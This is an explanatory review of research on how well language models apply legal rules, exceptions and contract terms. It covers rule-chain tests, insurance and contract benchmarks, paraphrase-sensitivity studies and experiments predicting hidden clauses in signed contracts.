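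The spacecraft Act requires at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. Let *H* stand for "has at least 500 hours", *L* for "has a licence", *S* for "is 60 or over", *O* for "the mission is orbital" and *V* for "has at least 1,000 hours". Then:

requirement met = (*H* and *L*) or (*S* and not *O*) or *V*

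The applicant is 59, has exactly 1,000 hours and has no licence. The ordinary route fails because *L* is false, although *H* is true. *S* is false because the applicant is a year too young, so the age exemption fails whatever the mission. *V* is true because 1,000 hours is "at least 1,000", and since one true route is enough, the applicant meets the requirement. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answered "ineligible" on all three runs, GPT-5 mini did so on two of three, and GPT-5.4 was right each time.

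Simpson and colleagues think that the models treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age. The rule's structure makes this reading easy. The exemption for 1,000 hours comes after "unless the mission is orbital", which itself qualifies the age exemption, so a reader may take it as another qualification of the age rule. It was similarly unclear what "unless that user is under 18" attached to in the image clause.

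Another applicant is 60, has 999 hours and a licence, and wants to fly an orbital mission. Claude Opus 4.6 got this wrong on all three runs as well. The orbital mission removes the age exemption, but that only puts the applicant back under the ordinary rule, which 999 hours and a licence satisfy. The equivalent mistake with the image clause would be to say that a customer may not count the people in a photograph because one of them is a user under 18. Counting people does not identify anyone, so the ban does not apply, and the lines about consent and age are irrelevant because they only modify the ban.

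All the models' errors in March were refusals of people who qualified or claims that the policy covers. To correct this, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a longer prompt for the spacecraft cases, with instructions to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now also approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, including some with 499 hours or an expired medical certificate, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. GPT-5.4 made one error with the longer prompt and none without it. The team tried only one revised prompt, and another might work. Still, anyone who writes instructions for a model that checks use restrictions should test them on cases where the exception does not apply, because Claude got more of those cases wrong with the longer prompt.

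### The same cases a month later

By April, six of Claude Opus 4.6's seven spacecraft failures had disappeared, though the model name and prompt were the same. GPT-5.4 had answered 56 of 58 insurance cases correctly and now answered 74 of 74, in a set that included 16 new cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the developers changed the models without announcing it, and that a company relying on a test score should expect it to go out of date.

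The two-case changes for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet could be chance. The improvement in Opus is too large for that, given the 70 wrong answers in a row, but the team's test software is another possible cause. An earlier version cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as errors, which lowered the model's score on the exception chains from 64 per cent to 27. The team also withdrew a finding about reasoning settings because none of its saved scripts could reproduce it. It deserves credit for reporting both problems, but they are a reason to treat hidden model changes as a likely explanation rather than a proven one.

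Because the best models were getting nearly everything right, the team wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, and 19 at its default setting, without reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. The three runs that made errors had one in common, granting cover in a case where the answer key denies it.

The policy never pays to repair a defective part. It pays for damage to other property that results from the defect, but not for "access damage", which builders cause in order to reach the defect. On projects worth at least £100 million, it also pays for access damage unless the defect is in the design, and on projects worth at least £500 million, it pays for access damage even if the defect is in the design. The case concerned access damage on a £200 million project, and the damage did not result from the defect. According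 to the answer key, the policy does not cover the loss, because the rule for large projects applies only to losses that result from the defect. The models applied that rule and answered that the policy covers the loss.

This kind of error would turn a prohibition into a permission, but it is less clear that the models were wrong. Damage that builders do to reach a defect is not, in ordinary terms, damage that the defect caused, so the special rule for large projects has little effect under the answer key. The text the models received does describe this gap in cover, which supports the key. But the person who wrote the insurance cases is not a lawyer, and no insurance specialist checked them.

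A 2026 contest on Japanese legal text offers a useful comparison because its problems come from outside the company. The winning system, described in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), combined the votes of nine "experts" built on language models and got 79 of 82 questions right. All three errors came from small words that set the scope of a rule. In two of them, most of the experts read an exception that began with "provided that" as a negation of the main rule. In the third, none of the experts noticed the difference between "all" and "any".

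### Rule engines

Simpson, Kozak and Doake are all affiliated with Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine as an alternative to having a model read the text for each decision. A language model reads the statute or contract once and writes its rules as code. A solver, a program that evaluates logical and numerical conditions, then applies this code to each new set of facts. The same facts always give the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which route through the rules led to it. Aethis is using the engine in a UK immigration pilot, where solicitors review its evaluations and make the decisions.

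The engine got all 225 cases right in March. This was nearly automatic, because it ran the same formal rules that defined the correct answers, while the language models had to work from the text. The paper describes the result as a consequence of how the engine works. It shows that a solver can evaluate *H*, *L*, *S*, *O* and *V* without mistakes, which was not in doubt.

A second experiment, on nine tasks from LegalBench, is more informative. The team wrote a set of rules for each task from its published description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rules. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right (94.8 per cent). Alone, Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8 per cent and Opus 4.7 got 92.6 per cent, calculated from the per-task scores. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but mostly because of the prompt format. On one task it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when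 the prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, its accuracy on the half of the questions used for scoring rose from 54 to 93 per cent.

The team picked three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine. These three account for 21 cases of its 29-case lead over Sonnet 4.6, but only 8 of its 21-case lead over Opus 4.7. One concerns a term in loan agreements that stops a borrower from moving valuable intellectual property out of its lenders' reach. The engine got all 27 cases right on that task, against 16 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for Opus 4.7. The team had access to all the test questions while tuning the rules for these three tasks, which probably inflated the engine's scores. On the other six tasks, which the team picked at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance. Separating the facts from the logic seems to help a weaker model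 with rules that have several parts, but to help a stronger one only a little.

For a use restriction, the engine moves the difficulty to the steps before it runs. It will give the right verdict on the fifteen-year-old club member every time if the whole image clause is encoded, and the wrong one every time if the encoding leaves out "unless that user is under 18". Models also make errors when they turn policies into machine-readable rules. Someone must still settle borderline cases, such as the shop camera, before the engine has a value for *I*. But a lawyer can check one formula more easily than a thousand separate answers.

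### Finding the rules before applying them

The experiments so far gave the model only the relevant text and a tidy list of facts. A company that wants to know whether it may use a product in a particular way starts with a description of its plans and a long agreement, most of which is irrelevant to the question. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to this situation. They extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, book summaries and contracts in CUAD, and kept 200 of them. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then complicated each rule over five rounds, for instance by adding "except where the assignment is to an affiliate" to a rule that requires consent to transfer a contract. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

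DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote 96 stories averaging about 750 words, each with a question that requires five of the rules to answer. People inspected the results. The tested models received a story, its question and a pool of 200 rules, and had to cite the rules they used. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the answers out of 100 on their reasoning as well as their conclusions.

None of the 11 models did well. The highest score was 53.8 (GPT-5.5) when all five rules came from one source and 50.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) when they came from several. In 72 per cent of all answers, the model did not cite all five rules. When it did, it still misapplied at least one of them about two thirds of the time.

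In one of three failures that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the model was asked what a plan owed in premiums and corrective funding. It applied several rules about the plan's situation but missed the rule that turns these findings into definite duties, so it described the duties as pending. A contract reviewer would make the same mistake by finding the revenue threshold in a licence but overlooking the clause that attaches an obligation to it.

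Another model applied an exception backwards. Unpaid fees earned interest unless the parties had an effective written forbearance agreement, which is a creditor's promise to hold off on enforcing a debt. The story contained only an email promising a future draft, so interest was due. The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement but concluded that this stopped the interest. With the image clause, the same reversal would lift the ban on identifying people because they had *not* consented.

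In the last case, the model correctly concluded that a corrected disclosure ruled out any need to notify or escalate. It should have applied this conclusion to two later rules, on documenting an invention and on amendments, but it assessed them as though it had never reached it. The answer was wrong even though each step looked reasonable. Such errors are hard to catch by checking individual steps, because the fault is in the link between them.

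Yu and colleagues single out exceptions as the weakest type of rule, which the 11 models cited and correctly applied 34.6 per cent of the time on average. But the average was only 35.7 per cent for rules whose meaning the researchers had reversed and 36.7 per cent for rules with extra conditions. The best category, conflicts between rules, reached only 42.7 per cent. A rule that the model never cited also counts as a failure, so the scores combine failures to find a rule with failures to interpret it. The low scores reflect the difficulty of the whole task more than the difficulty of exceptions in particular. Exceptions also cause errors in SafePyramid, a test of models that apply usage policies to live requests.

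The settings also lowered the scores, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the models allowed it. People who use a current model for a hard contract question will usually have it on. GPT-5.4's results on the 20 insurance cases are consistent with this effect, although the two settings differed on only one case. The automatic grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another more closely, at 0.94 to 0.98. This is probably good enough for comparing models, but a single score may be well off.

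### Silence in ten insurance contracts

All of these tests assume that the text contains an answer. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, 2026) allows for texts that do not. It uses ten short life-insurance contracts and 58 scenarios, such as a suicide 13 months after the policy began. Most of the contracts exclude suicide for 24 months, and one excludes it for only 12. Each model had to choose "covered", "denied" or "not applicable" for all 580 combinations of contract and scenario, and quote a supporting passage each time.

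To determine the correct answers, the researchers encoded the contracts as a database of linked facts. For each scenario, they wrote one query that returns the contracts that cover the event and another that returns those that deny coverage. A contract that neither query returns counts as "not applicable". One of the three authors, an insurance specialist at Prudential, reviewed the contracts and the answers.

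Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87.8 per cent of the 580 cases right, ChatGPT-5.3 got 72.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash got 65.2 per cent. All three were right in 283 cases and gave the same wrong answer in 33. The totals imply that all three were also wrong in six other cases. A majority vote of the three models, a common safeguard, would have been correct in 486 cases (83.8 per cent), fewer than Claude alone.

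The models made 430 errors between them:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Denied | 207 |
| Not applicable | Covered | 126 |
| Covered | Denied | 30 |
| Covered | Not applicable | 30 |
| Denied | Covered | 23 |
| Denied | Not applicable | 14 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. In 333 of the 430 errors, or 77 per cent, the correct answer was "not applicable" but the model gave a definite verdict. Errors about what the contracts do cover or deny were much rarer.

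Many of the 207 cases in the first row look like a difference in convention. In one scenario, a policy owner wants to borrow against the policy's cash value after a year. One contract has no clause about loans, so the correct label is "not applicable", but all three models answered "denied", citing the missing clause. They treated the silence as a denial, since an insurer that never promised a loan doesn't have to give one. Mridul and colleagues accept that the models may have used a different decision logic rather than overlooked text. Their definition of a gap in cover, which takes the customer's side, also groups "denied" and "not applicable" together.

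If "denied" and "not applicable" count as the same answer, 209 errors remain out of 1,740 verdicts, and average accuracy rises from 75 to 88 per cent. So roughly half of the errors are confusions between these two answers. The distinction mostly doesn't matter to a customer choosing life insurance, but it matters a great deal for a use restriction, because the effect of silence varies between agreements. A model that treats every silence as a refusal will probably be right about a contract that lists the authorised uses and wrong about one that allows any lawful use.

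The 126 cases in which models found cover where the label was "not applicable" are harder to excuse. One scenario concerned a loan on a joint survivorship policy, which insures two people and pays out after the second death. Claude recognised that only one of the ten contracts is of this type. ChatGPT marked nearly all ten as covering the scenario, apparently because each had some clause about a death benefit. Gemini marked most as denying cover and often quoted nothing more relevant than a description of the product. A model that made ChatGPT's mistake with use restrictions would read a general grant of rights as permission for a use that the contract does not address.

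Some labels are open to question too. In another scenario, a drunk driver dies in an accident and the beneficiary claims an *accidental* death benefit. The answer key marks this as covered under most of the contracts because they have no alcohol exclusion and still pay the ordinary death benefit, even though those contracts have no accidental death benefit. The benchmark defines "not applicable" as meaning that no clause governs the matter, so there is a good case for that answer.

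Claude's lead over ChatGPT and Gemini is weak evidence that it reads contracts better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the ten contracts, and the researchers used it for the first version of the database from which the answers come. They also drafted the scenarios with help from a language model. People reviewed all of this, but a model may find its own phrasing and way of dividing up a subject easier to follow. The overall pattern of errors on silence is more reliable, because it includes the two models that did not write the contracts.

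### Planted flaws

Another way to control the answer is to insert flaws into real contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this with texts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing the CLAUSE benchmark of more than 7,500 flawed contracts. The flaws are of five types: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct contradiction. Each type comes in two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law.

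In the simplest task, a model read an original or altered contract and judged whether it contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 on the CUAD contracts and caught 90 to 96 per cent of the altered ones, depending on the type of flaw, but its accuracy was only 47 to 50 per cent because it answered "yes" to almost everything. For legal ambiguities, its scores imply that it flagged about 92 per cent of the altered contracts and about 95 per cent of the originals. A program that always answered "yes" would have had perfect recall and slightly higher accuracy.

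GPT-4o mini flagged fewer contracts but was less accurate, at about 33 per cent on the same set, which is well below random guessing. It flagged roughly half of the altered contracts and four fifths of the originals. Weak reading alone does not explain this, and the altered and original files may differ in some way that the researchers did not intend. The originals also have flaws, as lawyers found when they marked existing drafting errors in CUAD contracts for ContractScrub, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.

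When the models had to locate and explain the flaws, other language models graded the explanations at about 4 out of 5 for clarity and about 2 for completeness. For flaws that conflict with the law, the tested models named the right law less than 14 per cent of the time. A person who relies on a clear but incomplete explanation cannot tell from its style that something is missing.

The labels need some caution. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the flaws, and a Gemini model filtered them for seriousness. Three researchers in natural language processing then checked a quarter of the data and accepted 98.6 per cent of it, with a kappa of about 0.98. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic but did not check the individual flaws. The researchers' high agreement is weak evidence of whether a missing sentence makes a clause unlawful, because they are not lawyers.

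All four models in the study are now well out of date. No rerun of CLAUSE on newer models seems to exist, but three tests from 2026 cover similar ground. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared how well models and older software find contradictions in privacy policies. The best combination of model and prompt reached a precision of 26.3 per cent, so almost three quarters of the contradictions it reported were not real. All the combinations together found 18 genuine contradictions, 15 of which were each found by only one combination. The older tools found none. Models have become useful for finding contradictions, but someone has to discard most of what they report, and the rest may be incomplete.

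*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted contradictions between distant sections of four long documents, one of them a software licence and development agreement, and divided each document among several AI agents. In some runs the agents reported none of the four contradictions in a document, although the study used newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The division of the work may matter more here than the models' reading, since no agent was given the whole text. One of the planted contradictions was a cap on liability in one section and an uncapped exception for data breaches in another. Many contracts have this arrangement, and a lawyer would call it an exception rather than a contradiction.

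The most recent figures come from *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents an open model for Japanese law and includes a comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 on 189 review tasks. In each task, the model advised a client on one clause that the other side had proposed. The correct points came from the official commentary on a set of model contracts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5 per cent of them, against 97.8 per cent on a separate drafting task. It also graded the answers, so the true figures may be lower. Missing half of the points on a single short clause is a lot, even though a good adviser might leave some out on purpose.

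An experiment outside law suggests that reviewing is hard partly because omissions are harder to catch than errors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of correct answers to 240 word-meaning tasks, some with two wrong entries added and others with two right entries removed, and asked them to repair each list. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 86 per cent of the wrong entries but restored only 38 per cent of the missing ones. It also proposed more than five incorrect additions to each list that was already correct. The smallest model caught 71 per cent and restored 10 per cent. These models are old and word lists are not contracts, but a reviewer looking for a missing exception also has to think of it without any prompt from the text.

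## Experiments on disputed wording and missing terms

Simpson, Kozak and Doake could calculate the right answer for the pilot aged 59 because every term in the rule was either true or false. Many real disputes are about whether a word covers a particular case. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. It is similarly unclear whether the shop camera "identifies" an unnamed visitor whom it recognises.

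Judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether the trampoline qualified. He discussed the answers in a concurring opinion, which accompanies a court's decision without determining it. He trusted the answers because, he argued, models learn from text of every kind, from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people use a word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "omniscience" argument. Newsom was more cautious later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether a person threatened with a gun is "physically restrained", and gave models only an auxiliary role alongside dictionaries.

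In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models can help courts estimate what the words of a contract mean. A judge's intuition may be unusual, each side can pick the dictionary that suits it, and surveys are expensive. A model approximates, at almost no cost, how most readers would understand the text. In their view, a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfectly accurate.

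In a 2025 animal-cruelty case in the District of Columbia, the judges had to consider whether the danger of leaving a dog in a hot car is common knowledge. The majority and the dissent each relied on their own ChatGPT queries.

### Two thousand paraphrases

Jonathan Choi tested the claim in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of the five contract disputes in Arbel and Hoffman's article, compared with 20 in the original work. He then measured how strongly various models leaned towards one answer or the other. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every candidate for the next token a probability, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of the two answers before the model has written anything.

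Choi found that the model's leaning changed considerably with the wording, whichever model he used and however he processed its output. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that how often the verdict itself changes matters more. They use Choi's published statistics to calculate limits on that frequency for GPT-4.1 on his five questions. The verdict changed in at most 1.8 per cent of paraphrases on one question and 3.0 per cent on another. It changed in 2 to 9 per cent on a third, 28 to 52 per cent on a fourth, and 31 to 47 per cent on the last.

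The wording mattered a great deal for two of the five questions and hardly at all for the other three. Even if only 28 per cent of paraphrases reversed the usual verdict, the lowest of those last figures, a litigant who tried ten at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding one that did. All five questions came from hard-fought appeals, and a judge would not know which group a new question belonged to without running the paraphrases.

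Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the machine-written paraphrases in Choi's experiment changed the wording substantially, so models may sometimes have reasonably answered them as different questions. Arbel and Hoffman add that the models saw shortened scenarios and could not reason before answering. They also note that Choi's two ways of measuring a model's leaning disagree. On one question, the method based on token probabilities implies that the verdict changed in at least 28 per cent of paraphrases, while the method based on confidence implies at most 3.5 per cent.

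Their other defence is that people vary too. Part of Choi's study asked about everyday words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical respondent was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the three models he tested there were 19.7 to 24.1 points from it. Only GPT-4.1, at 19.7, was clearly closer than a typical person. A tool meant to replace a survey should be much more accurate than one person, because if individuals miss by about 22 points, the average of 30 people should miss by roughly 4.

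### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They used 138 short insurance disputes that Waldon and other researchers had written from real policies. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident breaks the driver's satellite navigation unit. For each dispute, about 30 native English speakers had answered whether the loss was covered, with "can't decide" as a third option.

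The team asked 15 models about each dispute, putting the same question in nine formats. Fourteen were models that anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4. Most had little training beyond the initial stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The team chose them because Newsom's argument depends on that stage.

For each model and dispute, the team found the majority verdict across the nine formats and counted how many formats produced a different verdict. The shares below use those counts and are out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

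| Form of the question | Share of cases in which the answer went against the majority |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
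| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

All nine answers matched in only nine of the 2,070 cases, and five of those were GPT-4's. Some models' answers barely depended on the dispute, and three models gave the same verdict all 138 times when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

These figures overstate how unsettled the models were about the meaning of the policies. The formats at the bottom of the table use "disagree" or "not", and a model that handles negation badly will say "yes" when its own reading calls for "no". Some models' answers to these questions ran opposite to human opinion, which fits this explanation. Few judges would ask a model whether it disagrees that someone is not covered. But the plainer formats were also unstable. With the four most troublesome formats removed, the other five agreed in only a third of cases. A judge could easily ask a model to choose between two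 options, and reversing their order also gave quite different results.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models. On average, between seven and eight of its nine answers per dispute matched, and at least seven matched in 125 of the 138 disputes.

### Agreement with ordinary readers

A model can consistently give an answer that few people would give, so Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' token probabilities with the share of people who had said "covered". They report R², the proportion of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another. With the plain yes-or-no question, R² was 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the largest instruction-trained Llama model. No other model exceeded 0.27 with any question format.

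GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes, using a cut-off fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent. The 83 per cent slightly overstates how accurate the method would be for a judge, who would have no human answers to fit a cut-off to. Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in about one case in six defeats the purpose of such a tool.

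Martínez obtained similar numbers from questions in decided US cases and drew the opposite conclusion. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people on 78 per cent of the items, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear majority. Judges, lawyers and lay people often disagreed with one another as well, and Martínez concluded that models can match the public's view at least as often as courts do. The two studies mostly disagree about what the model should be compared with. An error rate of one in six seems high for an authority, but it may still be lower than a judge's when guessing what other people think.

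Another weakness is that, on the fitted line, the share of people who said "covered" rises by only about 52 percentage points as GPT-4's probability for that answer goes from zero to nearly 100%. For a model that matched public opinion, the rise would be 100 points. The team stresses that token probabilities are not a direct measure of confidence, but in practice GPT-4 could be nearly certain about disputes that divided people.

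In one dispute, an insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17 per cent of people thought the loss was covered, but GPT-4 was nearly certain that it was. The question may have caused the mistake, because it asked only how people understand "internal source". A bathtub is clearly an internal source, and the real doubt is whether paint is water. People who ask a model about one word in a clause risk the same mistake when a different word decides the case.

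Newer models answer more consistently. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new human answers to similar disputes and tested GPT-5 with fewer question formats. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its verdicts were fairly robust to changes in the question, but its agreement with people was still lacking. In *Speaking of Language* (2026), Schneider and Anastasopoulos similarly summarise the work to date, reporting that large commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones and agree with people to some degree, but sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. GPT-5 is several versions old, so current models may agree with people more closely.

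Models can also give different answers to a question repeated word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of legal cases and asked which party should win. The same model sometimes changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, even though it reasoned before answering.

### What a correct reading would be

Waldon and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2026), raise an objection that more stable models would not answer. They dispute that a model asked for a word's meaning reports how people use it. People rarely state the rules they follow when they speak, so most text about meaning comes from dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments, and a model asked for a definition probably imitates those. Suppose people regularly call installing a garden trampoline "landscaping" but dictionaries mention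 only plants and soil. A chatbot might then give the dictionary's answer and present it as ordinary usage.

Waldon and colleagues also got the models to reverse their conclusions by making small changes to Newsom's two queries. They searched for changes that would do this, so the exercise shows that manipulation is possible but does not measure how often a question asked in good faith gets a wrong answer. A party to a lawsuit has the same motive to search for such changes. Waldon and colleagues propose having a model argue both sides and letting the judge evaluate the arguments, which does not depend on the model having good judgment.

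In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein distinguish two problems. The reliability gap is that models are not always consistent, though the results for GPT-5 suggest that it is narrowing. The epistemic gap is that a consistent answer may still fail to measure what a text means. They argue that no experiment can close this second gap because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The same objection applies to surveys, because the parties may have used a word in an unusual sense.

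Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, question the assumption that a disputed term has one correct meaning. They use "ambiguity collapse" for a model settling on one of several legitimate readings of a vague or ambiguous term, bypassing the debate through which people normally settle such questions. "Landscaping" might mean making land look better, maintaining its plants, or altering the terrain, and the trampoline fits some of these readings better than others. A judge would compare the readings and give reasons for choosing one, and a later court could reject those reasons. The chatbot's answer to Newsom, that installing the trampoline could be part of landscaping, came with an explanation but was presented as fact.

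On this view, agreement between models can hide an open question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a test in which several models applied rules from Anthropic's constitution, the written principles the company uses in training. The models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The researchers who ran the test wanted clearer rules, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people differ. They would have been more worried if every model had given the same verdict.

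Their paper is conceptual and has no experiment. The existing experiments can't show how often models settle on one reading of an ambiguous text without being made to, because most of them require a yes or no answer. In the insurance disputes, only the human readers could answer that they were unable to decide. A person who asks a current chatbot to list the plausible readings of a clause will usually get several. The criticism is strongest where software requires a verdict, as when a company uses a model to approve or refuse requests under a use restriction.

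Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process that uses this instability. A model checks each case against several paraphrases of one policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. The process would send two of Choi's five questions to a human, but it will miss cases in which a model is consistently wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when it gave 70 wrong answers in a row about the spacecraft rules.

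### Terms hidden from signed contracts

In a 2026 article, Arbel and Hoffman answer the objection about ground truth with an experiment. They took signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and asked readers to predict what the missing clause provided. There is broad agreement in contract law, unlike in much of the law on statutes, that interpretation aims to find what the parties intended, so their own clause is a reasonable answer key.

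The main test used three contracts from US court files that sit behind a paywall, which made it less likely that the models had trained on them. Arbel and Hoffman wrote a dispute for each contract and four possible answers, so a reader who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time:

- A rapper's booking agency claims its commission after an injury forces the rapper to cancel a concert. The hidden clause entitles the agency to commission unless its own gross negligence stopped the show.
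- An injured worker hires a law firm and the next day accepts a 60,000-dollar settlement without telling it. Under the hidden clause he owes the full fee, which at the contract's rate of 33.3 per cent comes to about 20,000 dollars.
- A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the supplier charge for stock that it made because of a forecast.

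The readers were 465 members of the public recruited online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six models each did 20 runs without internet access. The public chose the right answer 55 per cent of the time, the students did slightly better, and the lawyers did so 59 per cent of the time. The models averaged 88.3 per cent, ranging from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

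The differences between the human groups were too small to rule out chance, but the averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between contracts. Members of the public were right 32 per cent of the time on the concert and 71 per cent on the legal fee. The lawyers did worse than both other groups on the bottles. Most of those who got it wrong thought that the company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract. This contract was also the hardest for the models, which were right in 84 of 120 runs, or 70 per cent, about the same as the public and the students.

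People and models that got the first question right then answered a second about the details of the hidden clause. About 26 per cent of the human readers and 54 per cent of the model runs got both right, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. In the bottle contract, none of the 84 runs that got the first question right also got the second. The hidden clause let the supplier charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage, but 81 runs chose the contract price, which is prominent in the first section. The models could tell that a duty to pay existed but not what its terms were. With a use restriction, the equivalent error would be predicting that an exception exists but getting its limits wrong.

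Two of the disputes are imperfect tests. In the bottle dispute, the correct answer is that the company must pay because it gave a forecast, and one of the answers marked wrong is that it must pay because the supplier had held the bottles for a long time. The hidden clause mentions both reasons, and Arbel and Hoffman admit that the second answer is tempting. In the concert dispute, a visible section of the contract states that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. This gives away most of the first answer, though it leaves out the amount and the exception for gross negligence. Models read long documents very carefully and could find that sentence, while online volunteers paid about 12 dollars an hour may not read as carefully.

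### Contracts rewritten or withheld

A model might do well without using the contract, either by knowing what such contracts usually provide or by spotting which of four answers sounds right. Arbel and Hoffman ran two controls to separate these explanations. In one, they rewrote each contract with a model's help to favour the other side, and kept the questions and answers the same. In the other, they gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute, and said the contract had been left out by mistake.

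| What the models received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The contract with one clause hidden | 88% |
| Only the title of the contract | 68% |
| A contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Without seeing any of the contract's terms, the models were right far more often than chance and more often than lawyers who had the whole document. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations account for about two thirds of the models' success and the specific text for one third. The figures in the table give the same split, since the models scored 43 points above guessing without the contract (68 per cent) and 63 points above it with the contract (88 per cent).

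The split also varies by contract. Removing the text made no meaningful difference for the legal fee or the bottles, but it reduced accuracy almost to chance for the concert. The concert contract, the only one of the three whose text clearly helped, states most of the answer in another section. This is good evidence that models use the text when it contains a strong clue, but weaker evidence for Arbel and Hoffman's larger claim that missing terms can be inferred from information spread throughout a contract.

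When the contracts were rewritten, the models' predictions moved with the new text, but not far enough, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate". If a customer has negotiated an unusual permission, a model will probably read it as closer to the usual term than it is.

A wider test covered 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with US regulators, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. A model from outside the test panel wrote the disputes and the answers. The six models were right 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did just as well on the 112 contracts filed after their training data ended, so memory of the documents can't explain the result. The models recovered 98 per cent of the hidden terms in promissory notes and 95 per cent in credit agreements, which follow standard forms. They recovered 76 per cent in employment agreements and 61 per cent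 in promises to cover the other side's losses, which the parties tend to negotiate.

Arbel and Hoffman also had a model classify each hidden clause as following or departing from the usual market or legal rule. Accuracy was 93.6 per cent on usual clauses and 59.8 per cent on unusual ones. These rates and the overall score imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual, and an expert might have classified some clauses differently. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and the hidden clause in each reversed a conventional default. One was a licence that let the customer transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent, so a model that filled the gap with the conventional rule would wrongly prohibit those transfers.

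The paper stresses that the models' 60 per cent on unusual clauses still beats every human group. But people never saw the 119 contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would do on those clauses. The lawyers' 59 per cent came from three other contracts, and the models could mostly answer the questions about two of those from the title.

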